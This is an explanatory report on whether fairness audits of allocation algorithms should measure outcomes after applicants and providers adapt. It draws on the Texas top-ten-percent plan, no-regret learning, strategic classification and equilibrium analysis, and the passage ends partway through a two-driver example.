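# Should fairness audits of allocation algorithms be run after users and providers have adapted?

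## What a fairness audit measures, and what adaptation changes

A fairness audit measures how an algorithm's decisions differ between groups of people. Auditors study systems that allocate something scarce, such as job interviews, loans, university places, paid rides or the top positions in search results. They usually collect records of the system's decisions, sort the people in them by sex, race or another attribute, and compare the groups. But people change their behavior once they learn how a system treats them, so a comparison made before that change can differ from one made after it.

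Texas university admissions are a well-documented case. In 1996 a federal appeals court barred the University of Texas School of Law from using race in admissions, and the state's public universities soon dropped affirmative action. Between 1995 and 1997 the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell from 20 to 16 percent at the University of Texas at Austin, and from 20 to 13 percent at Texas A&M. The state responded with the top ten percent plan, which from 1998 let any student who graduated in the top tenth of a Texas high school class enter any public university in the state. Schools with many poor and minority students would therefore qualify the same share of their classes as wealthy suburban schools.

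But a student just below the cut-off at a strong school could clear it at a weaker one. Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for Position*, followed six successive cohorts of eighth graders into high school, three from before the plan and three from after. Among students who plausibly wanted the guarantee and had a nearby school where they would rank higher, they estimate that at least 5 percent changed their choice of high school to qualify. These students chose schools with cut-offs on average 19 percentile points lower, often by staying at their neighbourhood school instead of attending a more competitive one. About a fifth of the white students who did this took a place that would otherwise have gone to a Black or Hispanic student. Minority students who did it displaced no white students on average, so the white share of the eligible pool rose.

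The increase was slight. The estimate is a little over 140 students per cohort in the sample, and Cullen and colleagues call the impact on the pool negligible, though they expect a larger one once families start choosing districts, as well as schools, with the rule in mind. Still, an auditor who counted the students in the top tenth of each 1997 class list would have overestimated what the plan did for minority students, however carefully they worked.

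Auditors can measure fairness on the behaviour in their records, on the behaviour they expect after people have adapted, or on both. Which they should use depends on whether people adapt at all, whether they adapt in the way some usable model describes, and whether they do it soon enough for an auditor to use the result. Evidence on one of these points is often weak evidence on the others.

### Static audits and the group measures

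A *static audit* takes the behaviour of participants as it stands when the auditor collects the data. *Participants* are the users and providers whose choices affect what the system allocates: applicants, drivers, sellers, families, but not the platform or agency in charge. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools prescribe an audit of this kind. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to work from historical data, meaning data from an employer's actual use of the tool, and to compute a selection rate for each group:

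Selection rate of group g = people in g whom the system selects ÷ people in g who applied

In the department's worked example, a tool passes 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. In this report, a *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in a stated outcome, here one percentage point.

Historical data may already reflect adaptation. If an employer has used a tool for three years, applicants may have learned long ago which phrases in a CV get them through. An audit of those data is still static if the auditor does not try to find out how behaviour will change.

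Selection rates ignore whether the people selected were suitable. The second measure allows for that:

True positive rate of g = qualified people in g whom the system selects ÷ qualified people in g

A lender that equalises this rate approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. The rate is harder to compute because a lender seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) includes a tolerance in both requirements, so the system passes if the gap between groups stays below some small number ε.

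Rankings need a different measure, because a ranking selects nobody outright and only makes some people easier to find. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each position j a weight v(j), the fraction of users who look that far down. If P(i,j) is the probability that the system puts person i in position j, then

Exposure of i = Σⱼ P(i,j) × v(j)

and a group's exposure is the average over its members. Their example has six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men on top. With the standard weights, v(j) = 1/log₂(1+j), the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a difference of 0.03 in relevance costs the women nearly half the exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30 percent, which fits the difference between the two averages better than their ratio.)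 Where money data exist, an auditor can replace exposure with earnings and take the average income that members of each group draw from the platform.

Behaviour enters all of these. Take a lender that approves everyone with a score of at least θ. Its selection rate for a group is

α × P(score ≥ θ, given qualified) + (1 − α) × P(score ≥ θ, given unqualified)

where α is the share of the group that is qualified. The lender controls θ. The rest describes the applicants, who can change it by studying, paying down debt, hiring a coach or cheating. The true positive rate is exposed twice over, since real improvement also changes who counts as qualified.

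### Launch, path and equilibrium

An auditor can therefore apply the same formula to the same system at different times and get different numbers. At launch, the data describe people who have not yet encountered the rule. Most of the foundational work on fairness metrics addresses this setting, and *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes that work as assessing outcomes at a single point in time. Later research tracked the consequences of decisions over time. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of that research is that a system can satisfy a fairness constraint in every round and still fail it over the whole period, or even harm the group the constraint was meant to protect.

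Measuring along the path means tracking the gap while behaviour is still changing. She and colleagues built a simulator to do this. A developer supplies the decision system, a model of how its decisions alter the population, and a fairness criterion. The program simulates many possible histories and scores each by how far unfairness rises above its starting level, on average and at its worst. In their lending example, a bank approves extra applicants from a group with lower credit scores in order to equalise approval rates. If those applicants default more often, their scores fall, the bank rejects their later applications, and a gap opens and grows even though approval rates were equal at launch. This can happen without anyone changing strategy, because credit scores move mechanically after a default. An auditor who sees the gap change therefore cannot assume that people are responding to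 the rule.

The third option is *equilibrium evaluation*, which measures fairness at the behaviour expected once participants have responded. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares it with a static audit of the same policy. In the paper's model, a lender sets approval thresholds for four racial groups to equalise their true positive rates, using score distributions built from real FICO credit statistics. Applicants then see the thresholds and may raise their scores at some loss of utility. In one version, manipulation takes away 0.1 and genuine improvement 0.9, on a scale where certain acceptance is worth 1, and applicants only ever manipulate. The policy looks fair on the original scores, but true positive rates differ between groups once applicants have responded. The same happens when improvement is within applicants' reach.

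The model behind these responses is generous in assuming that applicants know the threshold and their odds of clearing it by each route, and that they pick the best option at once. It is also simple, because an applicant's result depends only on her own score and the threshold, not on what other applicants do. A ride-hailing driver's income, by contrast, depends on where the other drivers go. To predict where behaviour settles in a market like that, an auditor needs a model of many people adjusting to one another.

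Sometimes an audit does not need to account for adaptation. *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2022) presents an audit that tests whether users would be better off with other users' recommendations. It assumes that tastes and recommendation policies stay fixed, and defends this assumption for cases where significant changes take, for example, weeks and the audit is short by comparison. That is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it does not justify relying on the certificate after behaviour changes. How long the certificate is useful therefore depends heavily on *adaptation time*, the calendar time between a change in the system and the point where behaviour has largely settled.

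### Regret, and a simple way to keep it low

The model of adaptation most common in computer science starts from hindsight. Suppose a courier decides each evening whether to work in the north or the south of a city. After a month she can compare her earnings with what she would have made by going north every evening, or south every evening. Her *regret* is the shortfall per evening against the better of the two. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, defines it over n rounds as

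Regret = (1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ]

Here uᵢ(a) is the payoff action a would have given in round i, and aᵢ is the action she actually took. A *round* is one occasion when participants act, see a result and can revise what they do. A learning method is "no-regret" if average regret tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs. When every participant's average regret tends to zero, their joint behaviour follows *no-regret dynamics*.

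The no-regret standard is modest. If the better district alternates every evening, a courier who picks the wrong one half the time earns as much as she would have by staying in one district, so she has no regret.

Modest or not, the obvious method can fail it. Imagine she always goes wherever total earnings have been higher so far. A run of bad luck, or of clever rivals, could make each evening's favourite the wrong choice, and she would earn nothing while either fixed district paid off about half the time. Hartline shows that every deterministic method has this weakness. The cure is to randomise, and the best-known way of doing so is *multiplicative weights*, or Hedge:

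1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight.
3. Afterwards, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power u/h, where u is what the action paid or would have paid, h is the largest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. Go back to step 2.

With ε = 1 and payoffs of either 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles whenever its payoff is 1. In this three-evening example, the north has a payoff of 1 on the first two evenings, and the south has a payoff of 1 on the third.

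| Evening | Weights (north, south) | Chance of going north | Payoffs (north, south) | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | 0, 1 | 0.20 |

By the third evening she strongly favours the north, but that evening it yields no reward. Her expected total is 1.37. Always going north would have yielded 2, so her expected regret is (2 − 1.37)/3, or about 0.21 per evening. That is large, but three evenings is a short run, and the guaranteed upper bound on regret per evening falls as the number of evenings grows. With a smaller ε, she would have committed to the north more slowly and lost less when it stopped yielding a reward.

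### Where low regret leads

Economists usually describe settled behaviour with a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Participants may randomise, but they must do so independently. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) allows their actions to be correlated. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no participant gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action. CCEs include every Nash equilibrium and many other distributions.

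Low regret leads to the second kind. Suppose we list what two couriers did on each of n evenings as pairs: (north, south), (south, south) and so on. A mediator draws one evening from the list at random and tells each courier to repeat what she did then. If both obey, each earns on average what she actually earned per evening. If one ignores the mediator and always goes north while the other obeys, she earns on average what always going north would have paid in hindsight. The most she can gain by committing to a single district therefore equals her regret. If nobody's regret exceeds r, nobody can gain more than r by committing, so the record of play is a CCE to within r. The approximation becomes exact as r shrinks to zero.

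The couriers' choices need not be independent. Suppose each earns 1 when alone in a district and 0 when they share it, and they alternate, so that one works the north and the other the south one evening, and they swap the next. Both earn 1 every time and neither has any regret. Two people tossing separate coins would collide half the time, but these two never do, so no pair of independent strategies produces their record. Their behaviour need not settle either. Hartline gives a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep answering each other's last move cycle through the same six pairs of actions forever, although the proportions in the record do settle. There is also a computational reason not to expect Nash equilibrium in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find one in every two-player game in a reasonable time, and people who learn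 by trial and error won't either.

An auditor using this model should therefore measure averages over long periods. If two groups of drivers take turns working in the better district, one evening's data will show an earnings gap that is absent from their monthly totals.

### Why use this model, and what it takes for granted

The main attraction of the no-regret model is that it assumes little about participants. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) describes the usual equilibrium theory, in which each bidder knows the probability distribution of every rival's valuation and works out the best bid given the rivals' strategies. Even with two bidders of unequal strength, the answer is a formula with square roots. A Hedge player needs only the payoffs of her own actions and need not know that rivals exist. Hartline calls no-regret "a relaxed notion of rationality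 that is easy to achieve" and treats it as a minimum standard, since a participant who always makes the best response also has no regret. If everything else stays fixed, a no-regret learner ends up at the best response, which is where Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's applicants begin. The model may be close to a literal description of some participants, since sellers on Airbnb, Amazon and Google's advertising market already hand their decisions to software.

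Conclusions can also hold when play never reaches equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues show that single-item first-price auctions achieve at least 63 percent of the maximum total welfare in equilibrium, and that guarantees of this type extend to no-regret bidders whose play never converges. This is of limited use to a fairness audit, because the guarantee doesn't cover how welfare is divided between groups.

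Because a CCE assumes little about how people behave, it can include behaviour that looks foolish. In one CCE of the same rock-paper-scissors variant, the players alternate between two outcomes, and each player loses every time she plays paper. She would win by switching to rock on those occasions, but the behaviour still counts as a CCE because no *fixed* action would have served her better overall. A stricter standard, *swap regret*, rules out such cases by comparing her record with what she would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another. Under the looser standard, an auditor may face a wide range of possible outcomes with no basis for choosing among them.

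The model also assumes conditions that only some allocation systems meet. Participants must face the same choice many times. They must also get feedback, though they can manage with less than the table above suggests. A courier who sees only what her own district paid can estimate the payoffs of both districts by dividing what she earned by the probability with which she chose that district, and entering zero for the other. These estimates are right on average as long as she keeps trying both districts, but she learns more slowly than if she saw both payoffs. Participants' goals must also stay the same, because regret adds up payoffs from different rounds, and the sum means little if a driver wanted money in March and short hours in April. Finally, the classical version assumes that an action affects only the round in which a participant takes it, so it does not cover a driver whose cancellations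 today lower her rating tomorrow.

A Texas eighth grader chooses a high school once, so the families who chose a less competitive one had no earlier choices to regret. They saw the incentive for themselves or heard about it from someone else. Their adaptation changed the fairness measurements, but no-regret theory gives no estimate of how large the adaptation would be or when it would stop.

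## Theory: how applicants' responses can reverse a fairness result

The simplest case is a fixed scoring rule with no competition for places. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, keeps that threshold for years and has enough money to lend to all who reach it. One applicant's approval doesn't reduce another's chances, so each applicant only has to decide how to respond to the rule.

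A no-regret learner facing a fixed rule ends up at the best response, because each action gives the same payoff in every round, so the best response is also the best fixed action in hindsight. If every other action's payoff is lower by at least d, an applicant with average regret r has chosen other actions in at most a fraction r/d of rounds, which shrinks to zero as r does. The wide range of coarse correlated equilibria also disappears when nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's action, because every such equilibrium then consists of best responses.

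How quickly an applicant learns to respond depends on how much she gains by responding. Suppose approval is worth 1 and coaching, which secures it, costs 0.3. The payoff is then 0.7 for coaching and 0 for doing nothing. After ten rounds, a Hedge learner with ε = 1 who sees both payoffs will put 2⁷ = 128 times as much weight on coaching and choose it more than 99 percent of the time. If coaching cost 0.95, she would choose it only 59 percent of the time. The slowest learners are therefore the people who gain little from responding, often those furthest below the threshold.

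Computer scientists study these best responses under the name *strategic classification*, in a framework that Moritz Hardt and co-authors set out in 2016. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants then decide whether to change the features it scores. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, write the utility of changing features from x to x′ as

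f(x′) − f(x) − c(x, x′)/B

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, c is the cost of the change, and B is the *manipulation budget*, the most an applicant will pay to be accepted. She manipulates only if the rule would otherwise reject her and she can get past it for B or less. In this version manipulation alters how she looks to the lender and leaves her chance of repaying as it was.

An auditor who accepts this framework can directly compute the end point of applicants' learning. But applicants will have reached that point only if they have had enough rounds to learn the rule or have heard about it some other way.

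### A stricter rule can become the less fair one

Suppose the lender is choosing between two thresholds, each applied equally to all applicants. The ordinary threshold, θ_C, maximises accuracy. The fair threshold, θ_F, maximises (1 − α) × accuracy − α × fairness gap, where α is the weight on fairness. If no one manipulates their score, the fair threshold has the smaller gap by design. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, asked when manipulation would give it the larger gap.

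An example with scores from 0 to 1 shows how it happens. In group 0 the scores are uniform, so a share 1 − t of the group scores at least t. In group 1 they have density 2x, which puts more people near the top, and the share is 1 − t². The gap in selection rates at threshold t is therefore

(1 − t²) − (1 − t) = t − t²

The gap is zero when the lender approves everybody or nobody, and it peaks at 0.25 when t = 0.5. An ordinary threshold of 0.6 gives a gap of 0.24 and a fair threshold of 0.8 gives 0.16, so the fair threshold would do better in a static audit.

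Now suppose every applicant can raise their score by up to 0.3. Anyone with a true score of at least 0.3 can reach 0.6, so the ordinary rule approves exactly the people a threshold of 0.3 would approve if scores were honest. The fair rule similarly acts like a threshold of 0.5. The gap becomes 0.21 under the ordinary rule and 0.25 under the fair rule, so the fair rule is now less fair than the ordinary one.

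| Possible rise in score | Ordinary rule acts like | Gap | Fair rule acts like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversal begins once people can raise their scores by more than 0.2, and it lasts until they can raise them by 0.8, when both rules approve everyone. It happens because the fair rule narrowed the gap by turning away people in group 1 who scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and these people can easily regain approval by raising their scores. When everyone can raise their score by 0.3, the fair rule approves an additional 39 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0, while the ordinary rule approves an additional 27 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0. Both groups are equally able to raise their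 scores, so the reversal doesn't depend on one group having more money or better advice.

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper generalises the example. It has four conditions:

- The fairness gap is a difference in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates (the share of unqualified people whom the rule accepts).
- Manipulation costs more the further an applicant moves her score.
- As the score rises, the chance of being qualified crosses one half only once, so there is a single most accurate threshold. (The paper's lemma puts the crossing at the overall share of qualified people, but its own proof gives one half.)
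- As the score rises, the chance of belonging to the advantaged group also crosses a set value only once, which gives the gap a single peak. For selection rates that value is the group's share of the population. For the two error-based measures, group and qualification must also be independent once the score is known.

Under these conditions, the fair classifier has the larger gap for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if θ_F is higher than θ_C. The proof follows the table. Manipulation has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and because both thresholds fall together, the higher one stays higher. As budgets grow, the ordinary classifier's gap therefore peaks first and begins to shrink while the fair classifier's gap is still growing.

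The theorem guarantees a reversal only for some range of budgets, so an auditor needs some idea of what applicants can actually do. In the example, when the possible rise is 0.1, the fair rule is still fairer, but by less than in the static audit.

The "only if" half matters as much to an auditor. A threshold of 0.2 has the same gap on honest scores as 0.8, which is 0.16, but it approves more people. If everyone can then raise their score by 0.3, the lender approves everyone and the gap is zero. In their 2023 paper, Estornell and colleagues use "selectivity" for narrowing the gap by approving fewer people and "inclusiveness" for narrowing it by approving more. They prove in the same paper that a more selective fair classifier reverses at some budget even without the single-crossing conditions. Ruling out reversal in every other case still requires error and unfairness to have a single turning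 point each.

A fairness constraint can make a lender stricter. In the example, the gap is widest at a threshold of 0.5, below the ordinary threshold of 0.6, so lowering the threshold slightly from 0.6 widens the gap and raising it slightly narrows it. This happens when the advantaged group is over-represented just above the ordinary threshold. A lender who cares moderately about fairness raises the threshold slightly, while one who puts enough weight on it may lower the threshold below 0.5 and approve far more people. The 2023 paper accordingly finds reversals most common at intermediate values of α, where a firm tries to become fairer without giving up much accuracy.

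Applicants' responses can also reverse which rule is more accurate. In the example, if people can raise their scores by 0.2, the fair rule approves exactly those with true scores of at least 0.6, the people the ordinary rule was meant to approve. The ordinary rule approves everyone with a true score of at least 0.4. A lender might then keep the fair rule's stricter threshold because it resists gaming, even though it no longer improves fairness.

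### How often the condition holds in data

Estornell and colleagues first checked single features in three datasets: criminal defendants with reoffending as the outcome, law students with the bar exam, and communities with crime rates. They tested four features in each dataset with three fairness measures. The fair threshold was higher, which is the condition for reversal, in 30 of the 36 combinations. This probably overstates how common the condition is among features in general, because they picked the four community features partly for showing a noticeable gap and a strong link to the outcome.

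The results were less uniform with several features. Reversals were common in the law school and community data with every classifier and fairness method the researchers used, but absent in the reoffending data. They suspect this is because group membership and outcome are less closely linked there, so the people who gain from manipulation look more like the population as a whole.

The 2023 paper used five datasets, dropping the reoffending data and adding data on income, school grades and credit. It describes reversals as "quite common" but gives no count. Its two-feature examples show the difference between selectivity and inclusiveness in real data. In the income data, the ordinary classifier accepted 63 percent of men and 45 percent of women. The fair one accepted 42 and 39 percent, closing most of the gap by rejecting more men, and it became the less fair classifier at some budgets.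 In the law school data, the fair classifier lowered the acceptance rate for white students from 64 to 62 percent and raised it for other students from 35 to 51 percent. It stayed fairer over a broad range of budgets.

The researchers simulated all of these responses by computing how each record would change if its owner had a given budget and used it well. Nobody in the datasets was trying to get past these classifiers, and the communities were not applying for anything. The experiments are good evidence that real data often meet the theorem's conditions, but they don't show what budgets real applicants have or whether they use them.

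An auditor can at least check easily for a warning sign by comparing each group's acceptance rates before and after a fairness constraint is applied. If the constraint narrowed the gap mainly by rejecting more of the advantaged group, the static result may not hold once applicants respond.

### Unequal costs and partial knowledge

The discussion so far has assumed that both groups could raise their scores equally. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) let the cost of manipulation differ between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) cites that work for the point that institutional inequalities can produce unequal results even when a classifier ignores group membership.

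The effect can be large. Suppose the threshold is again the ordinary 0.6, and members of group 1 can raise a score by 0.3 but members of group 0 by only 0.1. The lender then approves 91 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0, a gap of 0.41, compared with 0.24 in a static audit.

A lender who expects this may raise the threshold. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) cites a result by Milli and co-authors (2019) that accounting for strategic behaviour puts a greater burden on disadvantaged groups. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps out everyone in group 1 whose true score is below 0.6, but an applicant in group 0 now needs a true score of 0.8. Approvals fall to 64 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 0, a gap of 0.44.

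Adaptation can also help the worse-off group. If group 0 can adapt more easily, so that its members can add 0.3 and members of group 1 only 0.1, the ordinary rule approves 70 percent of group 0 and 75 percent of group 1, and the gap falls to 0.05. A city that pays for coaching in poorer districts might hope for a similar effect.

Even when both groups can raise their scores by the same amount, the gap narrows if the response lowers the effective threshold far enough below the peak. At a threshold of 0.5 or below, any response narrows the gap. At 0.6, the gap narrows only if people can add more than 0.2 to their scores, and at 0.8 only if they can add more than 0.6. Group 0's approval rate never falls in these cases, even where the gap widens, because places are unlimited. When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, approving more people from one group can mean approving fewer from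 the other.

These calculations assume that applicants know the rule. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, by Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, models applicants who see only a noisy version of it. Each sees the true weights on her features plus random error of standard deviation σ, and some applicants treat what they see as the true weights. On average the lower-cost group still gains more score, by an amount that doesn't depend on σ. But its members also put more effort into features that hardly count, so the group can end up worse off in utility, which an auditor who compared only scores would miss. In the paper's numerical example, the lower-cost group is 0.21 better off in utility when the rule is fully public. The advantage disappears when σ is about 0.67, and at σ = 1 the group is 0.25 worse off.

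A no-regret learner would stop putting in excess effort, since she would see each round that it was wasted. These results therefore describe first encounters better than settled behaviour. Avasarala and colleagues also study applicants who weigh the noisy signal against prior beliefs. Among these applicants, the disparities stay bounded and are often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

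A lender that keeps its fairness constraint secret to prevent reversal can harm applicants. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove that in their model, secrecy means fewer qualified people are accepted and makes manipulation harder for both groups, because applicants aim at the wrong target. They propose publishing a list of constraints that might be in force without revealing which one is. Applicants start out believing each is equally likely, act on those beliefs, and update them after every decision. In experiments, this gave smaller fairness gaps than either full disclosure or full secrecy. But Lv and colleagues also prove that beliefs converge on the true constraint. Applicants then know what disclosure would have told them, so the protection probably won't last.

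### When the response changes who is qualified

A borrower who pays down debt may become a better risk as well as look like one. If many people in a group do this, the share who are qualified changes, and so do some of the best-known results about fairness.

One of these is an impossibility result. Unless prediction is perfect, a classifier cannot satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity when the groups have different shares of qualified people. Error-rate balance requires the same true positive and false positive rates in each group. Predictive parity requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. Suppose a classifier accepts 80 percent of qualified and 20 percent of unqualified people in each group. If 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are qualified, then 86 percent of the people it accepts from group A are qualified, compared with 63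 percent of those from group B.

Penn and Patty point out that the proof holds behaviour fixed. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a standard, and they respond to the *stakes*, the reward or penalty attached to the decision. In the example, complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from 20 to 80 percent, so it is worth 0.6 times the stakes. If the cost of complying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 2 in group B, stakes of 1 lead 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B to comply, the same rates as above. Doubling the stakes for B raises its compliance rate to 60 percent, and both fairness criteria then hold.

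But the same decision now carries different consequences for the two groups, such as a larger fine or a larger benefit. Penn and Patty take no position on whether that is acceptable. They show that error-rate balance, predictive parity, equal stakes and equal incentives conflict in general but are compatible in a broad set of cases. An auditor therefore needs to examine the consequences attached to decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

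Equalising acceptance rates or true positive rates can also widen the difference between groups' incentives to improve, according to work by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cited in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025). The 2025 paper therefore constrains the difference in incentives directly. In its experiments, this constraint reduced accuracy most when the groups already differed on the features that the rule was supposed to encourage.

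Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow qualifications over many rounds. They don't model anyone's strategy. Instead they give each group four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, one for each combination of being qualified or not now and being accepted or rejected. If q is the qualified share today, then

next round's share = (1 − q) × g₀ + q × g₁

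where g₀ and g₁ are the average chances of being qualified next time for people who are unqualified and qualified now. Both depend on the decision rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that this process always has at least one equilibrium if the rule varies smoothly with the qualified shares.

The equilibrium depends on how acceptance affects people. It may give them resources and confidence, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect, or reduce their incentive to try. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of a group's qualified members and 20 percent of its unqualified members. After approval, 90 percent of qualified people stay qualified and 30 percent of unqualified people become qualified. After rejection, the figures are 70 and 10 percent. The qualified share of the group settles at 50 percent. If a fairness constraint makes the lender approve 90 percent of qualified members and 40 percent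 of unqualified members instead, the share settles at 60 percent.

If the figures for approval and rejection are swapped, so that approval reduces motivation, the group still starts at 50 percent, but the more generous policy lowers it to 44. (The example keeps approval rates fixed, whereas the lender in the paper adjusts its thresholds every round.) Two lenders could have identical data at launch and adopt the same constraint, but get opposite results. An auditor can tell them apart only with records of what happened to people after earlier decisions.

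Fines for unequal treatment raise the same difficulty. Montaseri and Gohari identify cases where a regulator's penalty for gaps in selection rates stops two groups from becoming equally qualified, as they otherwise would have. Whether a fine can eliminate the gap in selection rates also depends on its form. A fine proportional to the gap can guarantee that the firm closes it completely, but if the fine grows with the square of the gap, no finite fine can, because a small remaining gap costs the firm almost nothing.

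A result can be unstable even when there is no bias at the start. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models two identical groups competing for college places under a rule that gives equally qualified people from each group the same chance every year. Luck still puts one group ahead from time to time. If college helps everyone equally, the lead fades, though more slowly the more college matters. If the leading group's members also get a slight extra boost, for instance from better networks, the lead lasts. An audit of admissions would pass the college every year in both cases. The auditor would have to track the groups' qualifications for long enough to tell whether a lead is fading or has become permanent.

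### Bounding the change instead of predicting it

All of these predictions need details that auditors rarely have, such as how hard manipulation is for applicants or how a rejection affects their later effort. Auditors can instead assume only that behaviour shifts by some limited amount, and work out the largest fairness gap that could result. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive such bounds in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* and argue that a fairness guarantee should come with one, as a measurement comes with an error margin.

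Their simplest bound covers changes in how many people are qualified. It assumes that newly qualified people look like those who were qualified before, so each group's true and false positive rates stay the same. Each group's selection rate then changes only with its qualified share. If that share moves by at most B_g in group g, the selection rate moves by at most B_g times the difference between the two rates. With two groups,

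new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g B_g × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

Consider a lender that approves 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones in both groups, and an audit that finds a 2-point gap between the groups' approval rates. If the qualified share of each group can then change by up to 5 points, the gap cannot exceed 8 points. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between its approval rates for qualified and unqualified applicants, so its gap can change more when the qualified shares change.

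The second bound allows any change in applicants' features that leaves the link between features and qualification intact. Let ω_g(x) be the density of people at x after the change divided by the density before, and β_g the group's original selection rate. Then

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g √( β_g(1 − β_g) × Var[ω_g] )

Neither bound works well for the threshold example. Gaming there leaves the qualified shares unchanged, so the first bound, which does not apply here, would give no change in the gap. The second fails because everyone who manipulates their score lands exactly on the threshold, where almost nobody scored before, which makes the variance of ω_g infinite. In their own model of strategic applicants, Chen and colleagues spread the new scores over an interval above the threshold.

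An auditor can instead set bounds on how much applicants respond. If no applicant can raise their score by more than 0.3, but the two groups may differ in how much they raise theirs, the fair rule's gap could be anywhere from 55 points in favour of group 1 to 14 points in favour of group 0. That range reflects the uncertainty accurately, but it is too wide to help much in choosing between two systems.

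Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on American census data, comparing women with men. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. For classifiers trained on 2014 data and applied to the same state in 2018, the first bound was larger than the actual change in the gap but had the same order of magnitude. When they moved classifiers between states, the second bound was useful only for some thresholds. These were ordinary economic and demographic shifts, so the test doesn't show how large a shift people would produce in response to a classifier.

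Learning models can supply that number. Chen and colleagues test the first bound on *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which the share of people who follow a strategy grows in proportion to what it pays. If a share q is qualified, and being qualified pays W₁ on average and being unqualified W₀, the next share is

q × W₁ / ( q × W₁ + (1 − q) × W₀ )

This is nearly the Hedge rule from the previous section, applied to shares of a population instead of one person's probabilities. Replicator dynamics multiplies each share by its payoff W, while Hedge multiplies each weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h). The two rules are the same if W = (1 + ε)^(u/h). With W₁ = 1.2 and W₀ = 1, for example, a group behaves like a crowd of Hedge learners with ε = 0.2 for whom u is h higher when qualified than when unqualified.

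In an example with these payoffs, 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other are initially qualified, and a lender approves 80 percent of qualified and 20 percent of unqualified people in both groups. The gap in selection rates starts at 18 percentage points, rises to 20 after four rounds, falls to 15 after ten and 4 after twenty, and tends to zero as everyone becomes qualified.

The bound is much less informative over that distance. The qualified shares eventually move by 50 and 80 points, so the formula allows a gap of up to 96 points, although the true gap is zero. The formula doesn't account for direction, and here both groups move the same way. Chen and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that the bound overstated the change when selection rates moved together and matched it closely when they moved apart. The bound is therefore better suited to the next few rounds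 than to the equilibrium.

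## Theory: several equilibria can give several fairness results

Most allocation systems have too few places for everyone who wants one, or share a fixed demand among providers, so one person's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, a driver who heads for the busiest part of town does well if few other drivers go there, and badly if they all do. By contrast, a lender with unlimited money can approve one applicant without turning another away.

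When nobody's payoff depends on what others do, every coarse correlated equilibrium (a pattern of joint play in which nobody can do better by committing to one action) consists of best responses. No-regret learning gives a much looser prediction when places are scarce or demand is shared, because one system can then have many such equilibria, each with its own fairness gap.

### Two drivers and two zones

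Suppose drivers A and B each choose a zone every evening. The busy zone has 6 ride requests and the quiet zone has 5. A driver who is alone in a zone serves all its requests. If both choose the same zone, the platform gives A two thirds of the requests, perhaps because A has driven for it longer. The gap is A's rides minus B's.

| | B in busy zone | B in quiet zone |
|---|---|---|
| A in busy zone | A 4, B 2 (gap +2) | A 6, B 5 (gap +1) |
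| A in quiet zone | A 5, B 6 (gap −1) | A 3⅓, B 1⅔ (gap +1⅔) |

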